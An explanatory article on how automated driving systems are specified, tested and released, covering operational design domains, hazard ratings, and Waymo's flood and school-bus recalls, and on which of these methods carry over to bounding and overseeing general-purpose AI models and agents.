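# How self-driving cars are tested and released, and what carries over to general-purpose AI

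## What must be shown before a car drives itself

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task without a human driver, within set conditions. Its best-known use is the robotaxi, a driverless car that people hail with an app. Before a company removes the driver, it has to decide that the system is safe enough. It cannot determine this by reading the code, because much of an ADS consists of neural networks whose behaviour comes from training data. Developers instead use written requirements, test scenarios, simulation, staged launches and monitoring of the fleet. Makers of general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, have a related problem because they also release learned systems into situations that nobody has listed in advance. Since at least 2023, people have discussed whether the car industry's methods are useful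 for general-purpose AI.

The vehicle industry has settled on "absence of unreasonable risk" as its definition of "safe enough." Some risk, which engineers call residual risk, remains after every mitigation is in place, and a system counts as safe if society would accept that risk. The definition doesn't set a numerical limit, so most of the work is producing evidence and agreeing on how much is enough.

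### Who is driving

SAE International, an engineers' society, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) jointly publish the standard vocabulary, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021). It defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, in which the car may steer, brake or do both while a person supervises all the time. The term automated driving system (ADS) applies from Level 3 up. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person in the car has to take over on request. A Level 4 system doesn't need that person and has to bring the car to a safe stop by itself if something goes wrong. It works only inside its operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its developer designed it. A Level 5 system would have no such limits.

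The levels describe how driving is divided between the person and the car, and indicate very little about how well the car drives. Tesla's customer cars, for example, come with a feature called Full Self-Driving, which still requires a supervising driver and so counts as assistance, however rarely the driver has to step in. The company's robotaxis, by contrast, had covered nearly 2 million miles without supervision by the end of September 2026, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*.

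At Level 2, a crash usually requires both a software error and a driver who misses it, but at Level 4 nobody in the car is there to catch the error. A clean record with supervisors aboard is therefore weaker evidence of the software's safety than it looks, because the record is partly due to the supervisors.

### From sensors to steering

In a self-driving car, lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), radar, cameras and microphones only take measurements, and software does the rest in three steps. Perception turns the measurements into objects with positions and labels, such as a child who has stepped in front of the car. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. Planning then picks a path and speed that keep clear of those estimated positions, and sends commands to the steering and brakes. Waymo's public affairs manager, Claire Sands, attributed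 some of this software's work to the lidar at a panel in San Antonio in November 2026. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports her saying that when a child steps in front of a Waymo car, the lidar identifies the child, projects the child's path and adjusts the steering.

An error in one step can cause the next to fail. In June 2022, a robotaxi from Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, began a left turn across traffic along a feasible path. Halfway through, its software predicted that an oncoming car would also turn, but that car was going too fast to turn. The robotaxi braked and stopped in the middle of the intersection, and the oncoming car hit it. The engineer Missy Cummings recounts the crash in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, 2023).

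Some developers don't keep the three steps separate. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) describes a move towards "end-to-end" designs, in which one large network handles everything from sensor data to driving. This makes it harder for an investigator to work out which step went wrong than it would be with separate modules.

The last part of the system is the people who help the cars remotely. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) discusses two terms added in the 2021 revision of the taxonomy, remote assistance and remote driving. A remote assistant gives a stuck car information or advice while the ADS goes on driving, whereas a remote driver operates the car from a distance. Waymo's cars call for assistance when they meet something they cannot resolve, which works as long as few of them call at once. In December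 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dead light as an all-way stop, but many froze, and the remote staff could not keep up. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, reports that the cars made almost 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer that day and that people had to clear about 60 cars from the road by hand. A test of one car at one dark intersection would have missed the problem, because the shortage of remote staff arose from the size of the fleet.

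### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a system meets its written requirements. Validation means checking that a system built to those requirements is safe and fit for its real use. A car can pass verification but fail validation, for example if its requirements don't adequately cover floodwater.

On 30 April 2026 Waymo filed a recall of 3,791 robotaxis after one of them entered a flooded road in San Antonio. The regulator's report, quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, describes software that "may allow the vehicle to slow and then drive into standing water" on faster roads. Suppose the written requirement was "on detecting standing water, reduce speed". A tester floods a stretch of track and drives the car at it a hundred times. The car slows down every time, so it passes verification. In a real storm, the same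 car slows but continues into deep water, and the current washes it off the road, as happened in San Antonio.

In this version of events, nothing violated the requirement, but it lacked a clause about water too deep to cross. A thousand more runs against the same text would not have exposed the gap. Finding it requires knowledge from outside the document, such as observations of real weather or records of car accidents in floods.

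### Malfunction and insufficiency

The industry's standards separate two kinds of hazard in a similar way. ISO 26262, on functional safety, covers malfunctions, in which a part fails to do what its designers specified, as when a brake controller loses power or a programming error corrupts a speed reading. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. It also covers misuse that a developer could have foreseen.

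In March 2023, a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus. By the company's account, no sensor had failed and the lidar detected the bus correctly, but the software had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and rejected the lidar data that contradicted this estimate. More reliable copies of the same components would not have prevented the crash.

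The boundary between the standards is less clear than this suggests. ISO 26262 covers software bugs, which are departures from a specification. One could call Cruise's bus model a bug, but a learned component often has no specification at that level of detail. According to Ullrich and colleagues, engineers of conventional systems write down their assumptions and check the system against them. In a learned system, the assumptions are built into the architecture and the training data, and the choice of test data adds another assumption about where people will use the system. They conclude that the checking must also be done through data, and that the methods in use when they wrote were inadequate for this.

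ISO 21448 sorts scenarios, meaning described sequences of events on the road, by whether the developers know of them and whether the system handles them safely. That gives four areas:

1. Known and safe: the developers have identified the scenario and the system copes.
2. Known and unsafe: they have identified it and the system does not yet cope.
3. Unknown and unsafe: the system would fail, and nobody has thought of the scenario.
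4. Unknown and safe: the system would cope, though nobody has checked.

Developers try to shrink the two unsafe areas until the remaining risk is acceptable. The articulated bus crash seems to have come from the third area. Cummings writes that many experts had believed such a crash nearly impossible for a car with lidar, radar and cameras. After it happened, engineers could write down the scenario and test for it.

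A scenario can remain unsafe after a developer has identified it. Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones in the spring of 2026, and the company made corrections. Half a year later, in November, three of them entered a closed stretch of US Route 101, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, as CBS News reports in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The unknown and unsafe area is harder to deal with, because nobody can list the scenarios in it or measure its size directly. A developer can search for new scenarios and track how often surprises still occur. A third standard, UL 4600, covers the safety case, the structured argument that must connect all this evidence.

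### Driverless services in late 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, operates 4,000 vehicles across 15 US cities, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*. Its paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. A large share of these rides are in California, where Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 51,000 a day, according to state data cited by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. None of Waymo's cars currently carries riders on freeways without a driver, because the company responded to the California ban by temporarily pausing such rides in all its markets.

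Tesla removed the safety operators from its robotaxis in Austin in January 2026 and has since expanded to other cities in Texas and Florida. Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) counts 1,507 Teslas on the Texas register of automated vehicles in November, against 1,321 Waymos, but adds that a registered car is not necessarily carrying riders. Registrations can therefore overstate the size of Tesla's service, and miles are a better guide. Tesla has driven nearly 2 million unsupervised miles, compared with the 170 million behind the safety figures Waymo cited in the spring.

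Two smaller American services run in Las Vegas. Motional, which Hyundai backs, removed the human supervisors from its cars in December 2026. It serves only the downtown district, fixed pick-up points on the Strip, and some shopping and entertainment areas. Amazon's Zoox offers rides in a purpose-built vehicle.

The Chinese operators work on a comparable scale. Baidu (2026) reports that its Apollo Go service has reached 30 cities worldwide and had driven more than 390 million autonomous kilometres by the end of October, including about 34 million in the third quarter. Those distances may include driving with a person aboard, and Apollo Go is still testing in some of the 30 cities, including London. Pony AI's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), a stock-exchange filing, reports a fleet of 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and a target of 3,500 by the end of the year. The company's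 service area in Guangzhou now exceeds 1,000 square kilometres.

### General-purpose models

A general-purpose model is an AI model, usually a language model, that people can use for many tasks its developer did not list. The same model may draft a contract, tutor a child and, as an agent with access to a computer, write and run software. General-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time, or close to it, are called frontier models.

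Developers assess general-purpose AI models in four main ways. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. In red teaming, people or other models deliberately try to provoke harmful or forbidden behaviour so that the developer can fix what they find. A system card is a document the developer publishes with a model to report test results, known risks and safeguards. A frontier safety framework is a standing policy in which a company names dangerous capabilities, such as help with building biological weapons, and commits to stronger safeguards once a model comes close to having them.

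Baidu makes both self-driving cars and language models, and its quarterly report covers both. It gives the kilometres driven by Apollo Go, its self-driving service, and claims an outstanding safety record. For ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview, its newest language model, it reports second place among open-source models on a coding leaderboard. This choice of numbers is fairly typical of how the two industries present their products, though an earnings release is limited evidence because it is not a safety document.

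Self-driving cars and general-purpose AI also share some technology. Ullrich and colleagues describe car developers who take a pretrained general-purpose network and fine-tune it, training it further on a narrower task such as predicting the paths of other road users. They warn that checks on the original network no longer apply after fine-tuning, because it changes the network's weights and therefore its behaviour. Anyone who fine-tunes a language model for a new use has the same problem.

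### The early case for borrowing

In 2023, Cummings made the best-known argument for applying lessons from self-driving cars to other AI. She had spent two decades designing and testing unmanned systems and had just served as senior safety adviser at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator. Her premise was that self-driving cars and chatbots both make statistical guesses, whether about the next steering input or the next word. She drew five lessons from cars. First, automation moves human error from the driver to the programmer. Second, failures are hard to predict. Cars from many makers brake hard for no visible reason, and by May 2022 the regulator had received 758 complaints of this about two Tesla models. Third, probabilistic estimates are no substitute for judgment under uncertainty, as in the Cruise left turn. Fourth, models become outdated when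 the world changes, so maintaining them matters as much as building them. Fifth, a fleet can cause problems that no single car would, as when 20 Cruise vehicles lost their connection and jammed a street. She wanted regulators to set operating boundaries for AI systems and issue permits based on those boundaries.

Parts of Cummings's argument have aged badly. She held that language models could not cope with missing information, and that their mistakes produced nonsense while a car's could kill. Neither claim fits models that now carry out long tasks on real computer systems. Her evidence also mixes driver assistance with driverless cars. The Tesla braking complaints and the fatal 2016 Autopilot crash she opens with both involve driver assistance, so they reveal little about how well companies test a car before removing its driver. The record of driverless cars has improved, and Waymo reports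 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers have. Her lessons about maintenance and fleets have held up better, and the San Francisco blackout could have served as an example.

R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* draws the opposite lesson from the same history. It counts more than 278,000 deaths in US traffic from 2018 to 2024 and blames Congress for failing to pass two bills that would have spread driverless cars sooner. The institute concedes that the bills would not have prevented all of those deaths, and no one knows how many they would have prevented. Still, demanding more evidence before release also delays whatever good the system would do, a drawback that Cummings's essay mostly leaves out.

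A year after Cummings, the journalist Timothy B. Lee took up the comparison in *What the AI safety movement can learn from the self-driving industry* (2024), arguing that a productive safety debate "needs to get specific". He began with a 2016 survey that asked whether a driverless car may swerve into a wall to spare a motorcyclist, given that its passenger is more likely to survive than the rider. Such questions once took up much of the public discussion of driverless cars, but the problems that have since halted services or forced recalls involved standing water, closed freeway lanes, and a school bus with its stop arm out.

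## Defining where the system may operate

Before a company tests how its car handles standing water or a closed freeway lane, it has to decide whether the car should drive in those conditions at all. It records these decisions in the operational design domain (ODD). Engineers then look for hazards within the ODD, build test scenarios from it and limit their safety claims to it.

Under SAE International's taxonomy, J3016, a system's operational design domain (ODD) includes only the conditions in which it is "specifically designed to function". *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from Britain's standards body, BSI, uses the same wording. Snow is therefore outside a robotaxi's ODD if the vehicle wasn't designed for it, even if it can get down a snowy street unharmed.

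### Writing the conditions down

ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), gives developers a shared list of attributes under three headings. Scenery elements, such as zones, road types, lane markings and junctions, are fixed in place. A drawbridge counts as scenery because it stays in place, although it opens and closes. Environmental conditions are weather, airborne particles such as smoke, lighting and data connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the car itself, including its speed.

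If a developer names a broad attribute from the standard's list, the ODD includes everything under it, so "rain" includes a cloudburst. If the car can handle only light rain, the ODD must give a limit, such as less than 2.5 millimetres an hour. Limits can depend on one another. In one of the standard's examples, a car may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain.

An ODD for an imaginary city-centre robotaxi might look like this. The speed rule is ISO's example, and the other numbers are merely plausible.

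| Attribute | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery: area | A mapped zone of 60 square kilometres | Everywhere else |
| Scenery: roads | Paved streets with limits up to 70 km/h; signals, stop signs, roundabouts | Motorways, railway crossings |
| Scenery: roadworks | Sites with one marked lane open | Sites where workers direct traffic by hand |
| Environment: weather | Rain up to 10 mm/h; visibility of at least 100 m | Snow or ice on the road; standing water deeper than 5 cm |
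| Environment: light and data | All hours; a working link to remote staff | Loss of the link for over 30 seconds |
| Dynamic: the car | Up to 70 km/h when dry, 40 km/h in rain | Higher speeds |
| Dynamic: road users | Vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians | Parades and other crowds in the road |

Real ODDs aren't always so exact. In a statement to California regulators in August, Waymo (2026) included all rain and fog and all hours of the day. It ruled out driverless operation when snow or ice is "widespread" on the road, but someone still has to decide what counts as widespread.

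A numerical limit works only if the car can measure it. A developer can set a limit of 5 cm of water, but a camera cannot see how deep a brown puddle is. Developers can also overlook a condition or fail to disclose it. In *A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios*, a study for the US road-safety regulator, Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka (2018) used public information to fill in a sample ODD checklist for a driverless ride service. They found no information on standing water or flooded roads.

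### The ODD and the service area

An ODD describes the conditions a system is designed to handle, which may not include all the weather and traffic in the city where it operates. ISO calls the conditions where a car will operate the target operational domain, and the conditions around the car at a given moment the current operational domain. If it snows in a city two days a year, snow is part of the target domain even if the car's ODD excludes it. The developer then needs a plan for those days, such as suspending the service.

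The ODD can also be much larger than the area a company serves. In November 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles extended Waymo's permit to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California as far as the Mexican border. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reported that the company had announced no plan or timetable for serving the new areas. Carrying passengers there also involves the California Public Utilities Commission, whose *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (14 August 2026) approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan for an expanded ODD and a new vehicle, the Ojai, after the Department of Motor Vehicles had approved both. A map of the approved ODD is therefore a poor guide to where someone can hail a car, and it is even less reliable for judging where the company has gained experience.

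### Reaching the boundary

Under guidance from the University of York, a developer should show that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. A developer who cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough within those conditions may have to narrow them.

While driving, the ADS keeps comparing the conditions around it with its ODD. It should also predict when it will leave the ODD, for instance because heavy rain is approaching, early enough to respond. ISO describes three responses. The system can switch to a degraded mode, such as a lower top speed. It can ask a person to take over, if someone is ready to do so. Or it can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which ends in a minimal risk condition, usually a stop in the safest place the car can reach.

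Engineers disagree about where a car can stop safely enough. Thorn and colleagues describe a dispute over stopping in the lane of travel. Stopping there may be reasonable on a slow city street with good visibility, but it risks a collision just past a blind curve on a fast rural road. Pulling off the road may be safer, but from the middle lane of a freeway it takes several lane changes, and a car that has just lost a sensor may be unable to make them.

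All of this depends on the car detecting that it has left its ODD. If the software classifies deep water as a wet road, it won't start a fallback, because it hasn't detected that the car is outside the ODD. ISO therefore calls for tests inside the ODD, across its boundary and outside it, including attempts to switch the system on where it should stay off.

### Small domains for simple guards

One way to rely less on the car's learned perception is to add a simple guard that can override it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that nobody can currently give strong assurance for a large learned component, because testing covers too few situations and its inner workings are opaque. They would instead seek assurance for guards built by conventional engineering. No simple guard can cover all of driving, so each gets its own small domain,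 a "micro-ODD".

Their shorter paper, *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), gives the example of automatic emergency braking, with a micro-ODD of "forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph". Radar measures the gap ahead, and a control law derived from vehicle dynamics applies the brakes. Engineers can analyse this guard thoroughly. Other guards would cover other situations, such as city traffic. A detector would recognise the current micro-ODD and select the matching guard.

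Bloomfield and Rushby concede that such guards are crude and may brake unnecessarily, or so hard that the car is hit from behind. They suggest a separate learned safety system that acts earlier and more gently. For example, if the main system identified an object as a cardboard box and prepared to drive over it, the emergency guard would detect an unidentified obstruction at the last moment and brake hard. The safety system could have changed lanes well before then.

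The detector is the weak spot. If it chooses the city guard on a highway, it doesn't matter how well the highway guard has been assured. The longer report suggests the detector might work without AI, while the workshop paper predicts that it will need machine learning, though for a fairly simple task. Micro-ODDs reduce the amount of learned perception that engineers have to trust, but may not eliminate it.

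### Khlaaf's proposal for AI in general

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer then at the security firm Trail of Bits, suggested using ODDs well beyond cars. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), she argued that assessing the risk of a general-purpose model is intractable without a defined domain, because there are too many possible applications. She wanted a separate risk assessment for each intended use, much as aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements. She saw no reason to begin with the much harder job of assessing a model for every conceivable task.

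Her taxonomy has five categories:

- the application, from a list of 17 fields such as health, law and finance
- the people involved, including users, data subjects and any human meant to supervise
- the "vector", meaning the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as training data or an interface
- protected characteristics, such as age, disability and race
- assets, such as data, money and computing power

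An assessor chooses an application, works through combinations of the other categories and lists the hazards that could arise in each. The assessor gives each hazard a risk index, which is its probability multiplied by its severity. The developer then adds mitigations and recalculates the index until no undesirable risk remains.

This is a sensible way to organise a search for hazards, and it prevents a developer from presenting a general benchmark score as evidence of safety in, say, a hospital. But a car's ODD sets conditions that the car can enter or leave, and the taxonomy provides no way to detect an exit. Some of its categories, such as race and disability, affect who gets hurt but aren't conditions of that kind. The taxonomy also omits probabilities. Khlaaf calls estimating them an open problem and leaves it outside the paper's scope.

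*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operational design domain (ODD) for AI agents, defined as a certified subset of the states the world could be in. The system estimates the current state and gets a yes-or-no verdict on whether it may act. Further limits set how much autonomy it has, which tools it may use and how long it may run before a checkpoint. In the paper's example, a care robot plans to visit three rooms. The system blocks one visit because the room is closed for a clinical procedure, and allows another through a dim corridor at reduced speed. A separate, earlier layer checks the plan against the user's intent and the applicable policies, because information about the corridor doesn't show whether anyone should have asked for the visit.

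### An ODD for a coding agent

Many AI agents work only on computers, where limits are often easier to enforce than on a road. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a draft framework for banks, sketch the boundary of a coding agent that works on internal software. It may read code, run tests and open a pull request, which is a proposed change for someone to review. It may not merge the change, deploy it or touch passwords and access controls. Their catalogue of controls also includes network restrictions and budgets for steps, time and money. With illustrative values filled in, a full set of limits could look like this:

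| Condition | Limit | Can software enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories | Three repositories of an internal billing service | Yes, with an access token that opens nothing else |
| Tools and actions | Read, test, draft, open pull requests; no merging or deployment | Yes, with permissions |
| Network | An internal package store and a documentation site | Mostly; a firewall blocks other addresses but not every misuse of these two |
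| Spending | $50 per task | Yes, with a counter that ends the session |
| Duration | Four hours or 500 steps | Yes, in the same way |
| Review | A person checks every change before merging | Partly; software can require a click but not attention |
| Kind of work | Bug fixes that leave customers' charges unchanged | Partly; software can lock files but may miss an indirect effect |
| User's purpose | Legitimate work for the employer | No |

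The last row has no equivalent in the robotaxi's ODD. Suppose a user asks for a script that lists every customer whose card expires next month. The list might be for reminder emails or for fraud, and the request, the files and the finished code could be identical in both cases. A login identifies the user but doesn't show why they want the list. Another model can check the conversation for suspicious signs, but it can only estimate the user's purpose, and a careful user may leave no signs.

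A rule requiring human review should be backed by evidence that reviewers are really checking the agent's proposals. Hsu and colleagues would look at approval logs to see whether reviewers take time, edit proposals and sometimes reject them. If reviewers approve everything by reflex, the framework places the agent in a higher autonomy tier, regardless of its settings. They also suggest adding harmless but wrong proposals to the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch.

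When a request falls outside the domain, the agent should recognise this and halt, refuse or pass the request to a person. Stopping is usually safer for this agent than for a car on a freeway, largely because the limits keep the agent away from live systems and an unmerged change on a branch has no effect. An agent that stops halfway through altering a live database could leave the database unusable. For agents that act without approval, Hsu and colleagues therefore ask for evidence that the system can limit damage, preserve data and undo its changes.

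### When the user chooses the domain

The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't choose its tasks the way a robotaxi company chooses its streets, because users decide the tasks, often by typing something the developer never considered. Bloomfield and Rushby raise this objection themselves, noting that a developer who doesn't know where people will deploy a language model cannot anticipate the specific hazards.

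A language model also keeps its abilities outside any domain that the developer declares. It can be dangerous there because it works well, whereas a car outside its ODD is dangerous mainly because it may drive badly. Labelling a model "for office use" doesn't remove what it learned in training about chemistry or breaking into computers.

The usual reply is that the ODD should be defined for a product, not for the model inside it. Whoever deploys the product can choose its users, data and tools. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a medical adviser built on a language model, which does not need to query the model about chemical weapons and should be unable to.

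Decent evidence supports this reply where the harm would come from an action. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined the rules for three specialised agents: a customer-service agent, an in-car voice assistant and a medical-records assistant. They judged that ordinary code could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant requirements (74%), usually with a simple check, such as one that stops an airline agent from cancelling a flight the customer has already taken. When the enforceable rules appeared only in the agent's instructions, violations occurred in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. Code eliminated a large class of these violations without making the agents less useful. The sample is small, and the researchers used language models to write the medical rules, so the 74% may not hold for other products.

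The other rules concerned things like tone, invented facts and common sense. One barred the agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asked for it. Hong and colleagues point out that code could fully enforce a cruder version, which blocks compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". That version would deny compensation to a customer who wrote "I want my money back".

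The reply is much weaker for products that are deliberately open-ended. Hong and colleagues found no verifiable rules that applied across tasks in any of 55 safety and security benchmarks for general-purpose agents. The five benchmarks that did have such rules were all for specialised agents. Most benchmarks for specialised agents lacked them too, so the finding doesn't prove that such rules are impossible for general-purpose agents. Hsu and colleagues face the same difficulty with company platforms where staff build their own agents. The bank BNY reports that 20,000 employees do so on one platform. A single ODD for all those agents would be too broad to restrict anything, so the framework sets a ceiling for the platform instead: a maximum level of autonomy, a list of actions that the software makes unavailable, and barriers between sets of data. This limits the damage an agent can do while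 leaving its tasks open.

A public chatbot has fewer such limits, because much of what it produces is text and a user can carry out the harmful action elsewhere. Its developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests and can filter its answers, but both methods depend on judging what a request is for. If the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filters or any deployer's limits.

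## From hazards to requirements to tests

Once a developer decides that its cars will drive near schools, it has to work out what the cars must do there and how to check that they do it. A verification plan organises this work by linking each hazard to a safety goal, each goal to requirements, and each requirement to tests with pass criteria that engineers fix in advance. The engineers then add the test results and keep a record of all the links, known as traceability.

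The table follows one road rule through such a plan. In Texas, drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus showing its stop signals. The table's wording and numbers are illustrative, not Waymo's.

| Link | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car drives past a school bus while children are crossing the road |
| Safety goal | The car never passes a bus that is loading or unloading |
| Requirement | After stopping for a bus with red lights flashing or stop arm out, the car stays still until the lights are off and the arm is in |
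| Test item | A bus keeps its arm out for 60 seconds while traffic queues behind the car. Pass: no forward movement in any of 200 runs |
| Result | Passes and failures, with the software version |
| Record | Links from the hazard to the result, and from the software to every test that depends on it |

If a test fails, engineers can use the record to find the hazard that the car no longer controls. If the software changes, they can look up which tests to repeat.

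*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar scheme at Waymo. Specialists write the requirements and attach "measurable and explicit verification items" to each. A release can go ahead even if a requirement has no passing result, but staff assess the risk of releasing and track it if it is above "Very Low". For road rules, staff first have to interpret the law well enough to test whether the car follows it. They then set minimum scores for groups of scenarios and, for the most important rules, target rates for real driving. The paper doesn't give the targets.

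### Rating a hazard

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, rates hazards so that engineers can put the most effort into the worst ones. It uses three factors:

| Class | Severity | Exposure to the situation | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very rare | At least 99% of people could avoid the harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Under 1% of driving time | 90% to 99% could |
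| 3 | Survival uncertain, or death | 1% to 10% | Fewer than 90% could |
| 4 | | Over 10% | |

The result is an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. The standard assigns the level with a lookup table, but adding the three class numbers gives the same answer. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below that, ordinary quality management is enough. A higher level requires more rigorous design and testing.

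Passing a stopped school bus could kill a child, so severity is 3. Controllability is also 3, because a driverless car has nobody aboard to brake and a child can't be expected to jump clear. Exposure depends on how it is measured. A car spends well under 1% of its time near stopped school buses, which gives class 2 and ASIL B. But the standard also lets engineers measure exposure by frequency, and a situation that occurs roughly once a month or more is class 3. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, spoke of thousands of school bus encounters a week in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. For a fleet of about 3,000 cars, that is at least two or three encounters per car each month, which raises exposure to class 3 and the hazard to ASIL C.

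ISO 26262 applies these ratings to hazards caused by malfunctions. If the car passes the bus because its designers overlooked something, the hazard falls under ISO 21448, which doesn't assign ASILs.

### Hazards without a broken part

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a way of finding hazards that arise when every part works. It grew out of an accident model that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson proposed in the early 2000s, according to *From Silos to Systems* (2024). Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of controllers, including people, with the commands each one gives and the feedback it receives. For every command, they ask how it could be unsafe. For a robotaxi's command to move off from a school bus, the four standard possibilities are:

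1. The command never comes, and the car blocks an ambulance.
2. It comes while the stop arm is out.
3. It comes at the wrong moment, for instance just before the last child has crossed.
4. It lasts too long, and a short move to make room carries the car past the bus.

Finally, the analysts look for reasons why a controller might give each unsafe command, such as wrong information or another goal taking priority. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that a control loop can produce a loss even when every component works properly. Something very similar happened with Waymo's cars and school buses.

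### The school bus recall

Waymo explained the defect in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Its cars have a feature to stop them blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the intentions of other road users. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on. The feature had not caused this before the release, and the prediction change applied to road users in general.

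Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. That day in Atlanta, one of its cars stopped at a side street and then drove around the front of a school bus, close to children getting off (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Engineers found the cause in October, and between 5 and 17 November the company installed a fix across the fleet that prioritized staying still for the bus over getting out of the way. When Waymo filed the recall for 3,067 vehicles in December, it knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

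The fix changed the priority between two behaviours, which suggests that the requirements either didn't settle the conflict between them or settled it wrongly. An STPA might have found this, though it is much easier to see afterwards. The tests before release also didn't stop the problem. A hundred ordinary bus encounters might well have gone smoothly. Even if there were only 2,000 encounters a week, 12 citations in seven weeks would be fewer than one per thousand encounters, although police and cameras surely missed some violations. A useful test would have had to create a situation in which the car calculated that it was blocking someone. It isn't publicly known whether Waymo had such a test, or whether its traceability record required repeating the bus tests after a change to prediction.

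The violations continued after the fix. Austin's school district counted five after a letter from Waymo dated 5 November, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. The rollout took until 17 November, so some early violations may have involved cars that didn't have the fix yet. In early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers to test two of its cars. This is a reasonable way to check whether the software recognises different buses, but a parking lot lacks most of the traffic that cars meet on the road.

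On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on a road with two lanes each way. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car's software sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The weak point here was a person's answer, whereas the November fix had addressed a different problem. A complete plan would also need a requirement for this case, such as keeping the car stopped if its camera data conflicts with the agent's answer. The NTSB, which investigates accidents, had not determined the probable cause when it released this preliminary account.

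In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified came after the software fix (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). The fix may still have helped, because the defective software was on the road for about two months and the period after the fix may have been longer. A comparison would need the number of incidents and school bus encounters in each period, but the regulator's filing marks the incident totals as confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). NHTSA had asked Waymo for every car's encounters, the rules for when a car or remote agent may decide to proceed, and all relevant test results (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). The recall report includes none of this, and its field for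 the cause is blank. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

The company and the school district also disagreed about the pass criterion. Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district wanted a guarantee that the cars would obey the law, and asked Waymo to stay off the roads during school runs until it could give one. Human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 school bus violations a year, so a fleet could easily meet Waymo's criterion and still fail the district's.

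### When data replaces the specification

In a car with separate modules, engineers can divide the school bus requirement into smaller ones. Perception must detect the flashing lights from a certain distance, and planning must hold the brakes while they flash. An end-to-end network may have no internal signal for "bus with lights flashing", in which case engineers can't check the smaller requirements separately. Some end-to-end designs expose intermediate results, but without those, engineers can test only how the car drives.

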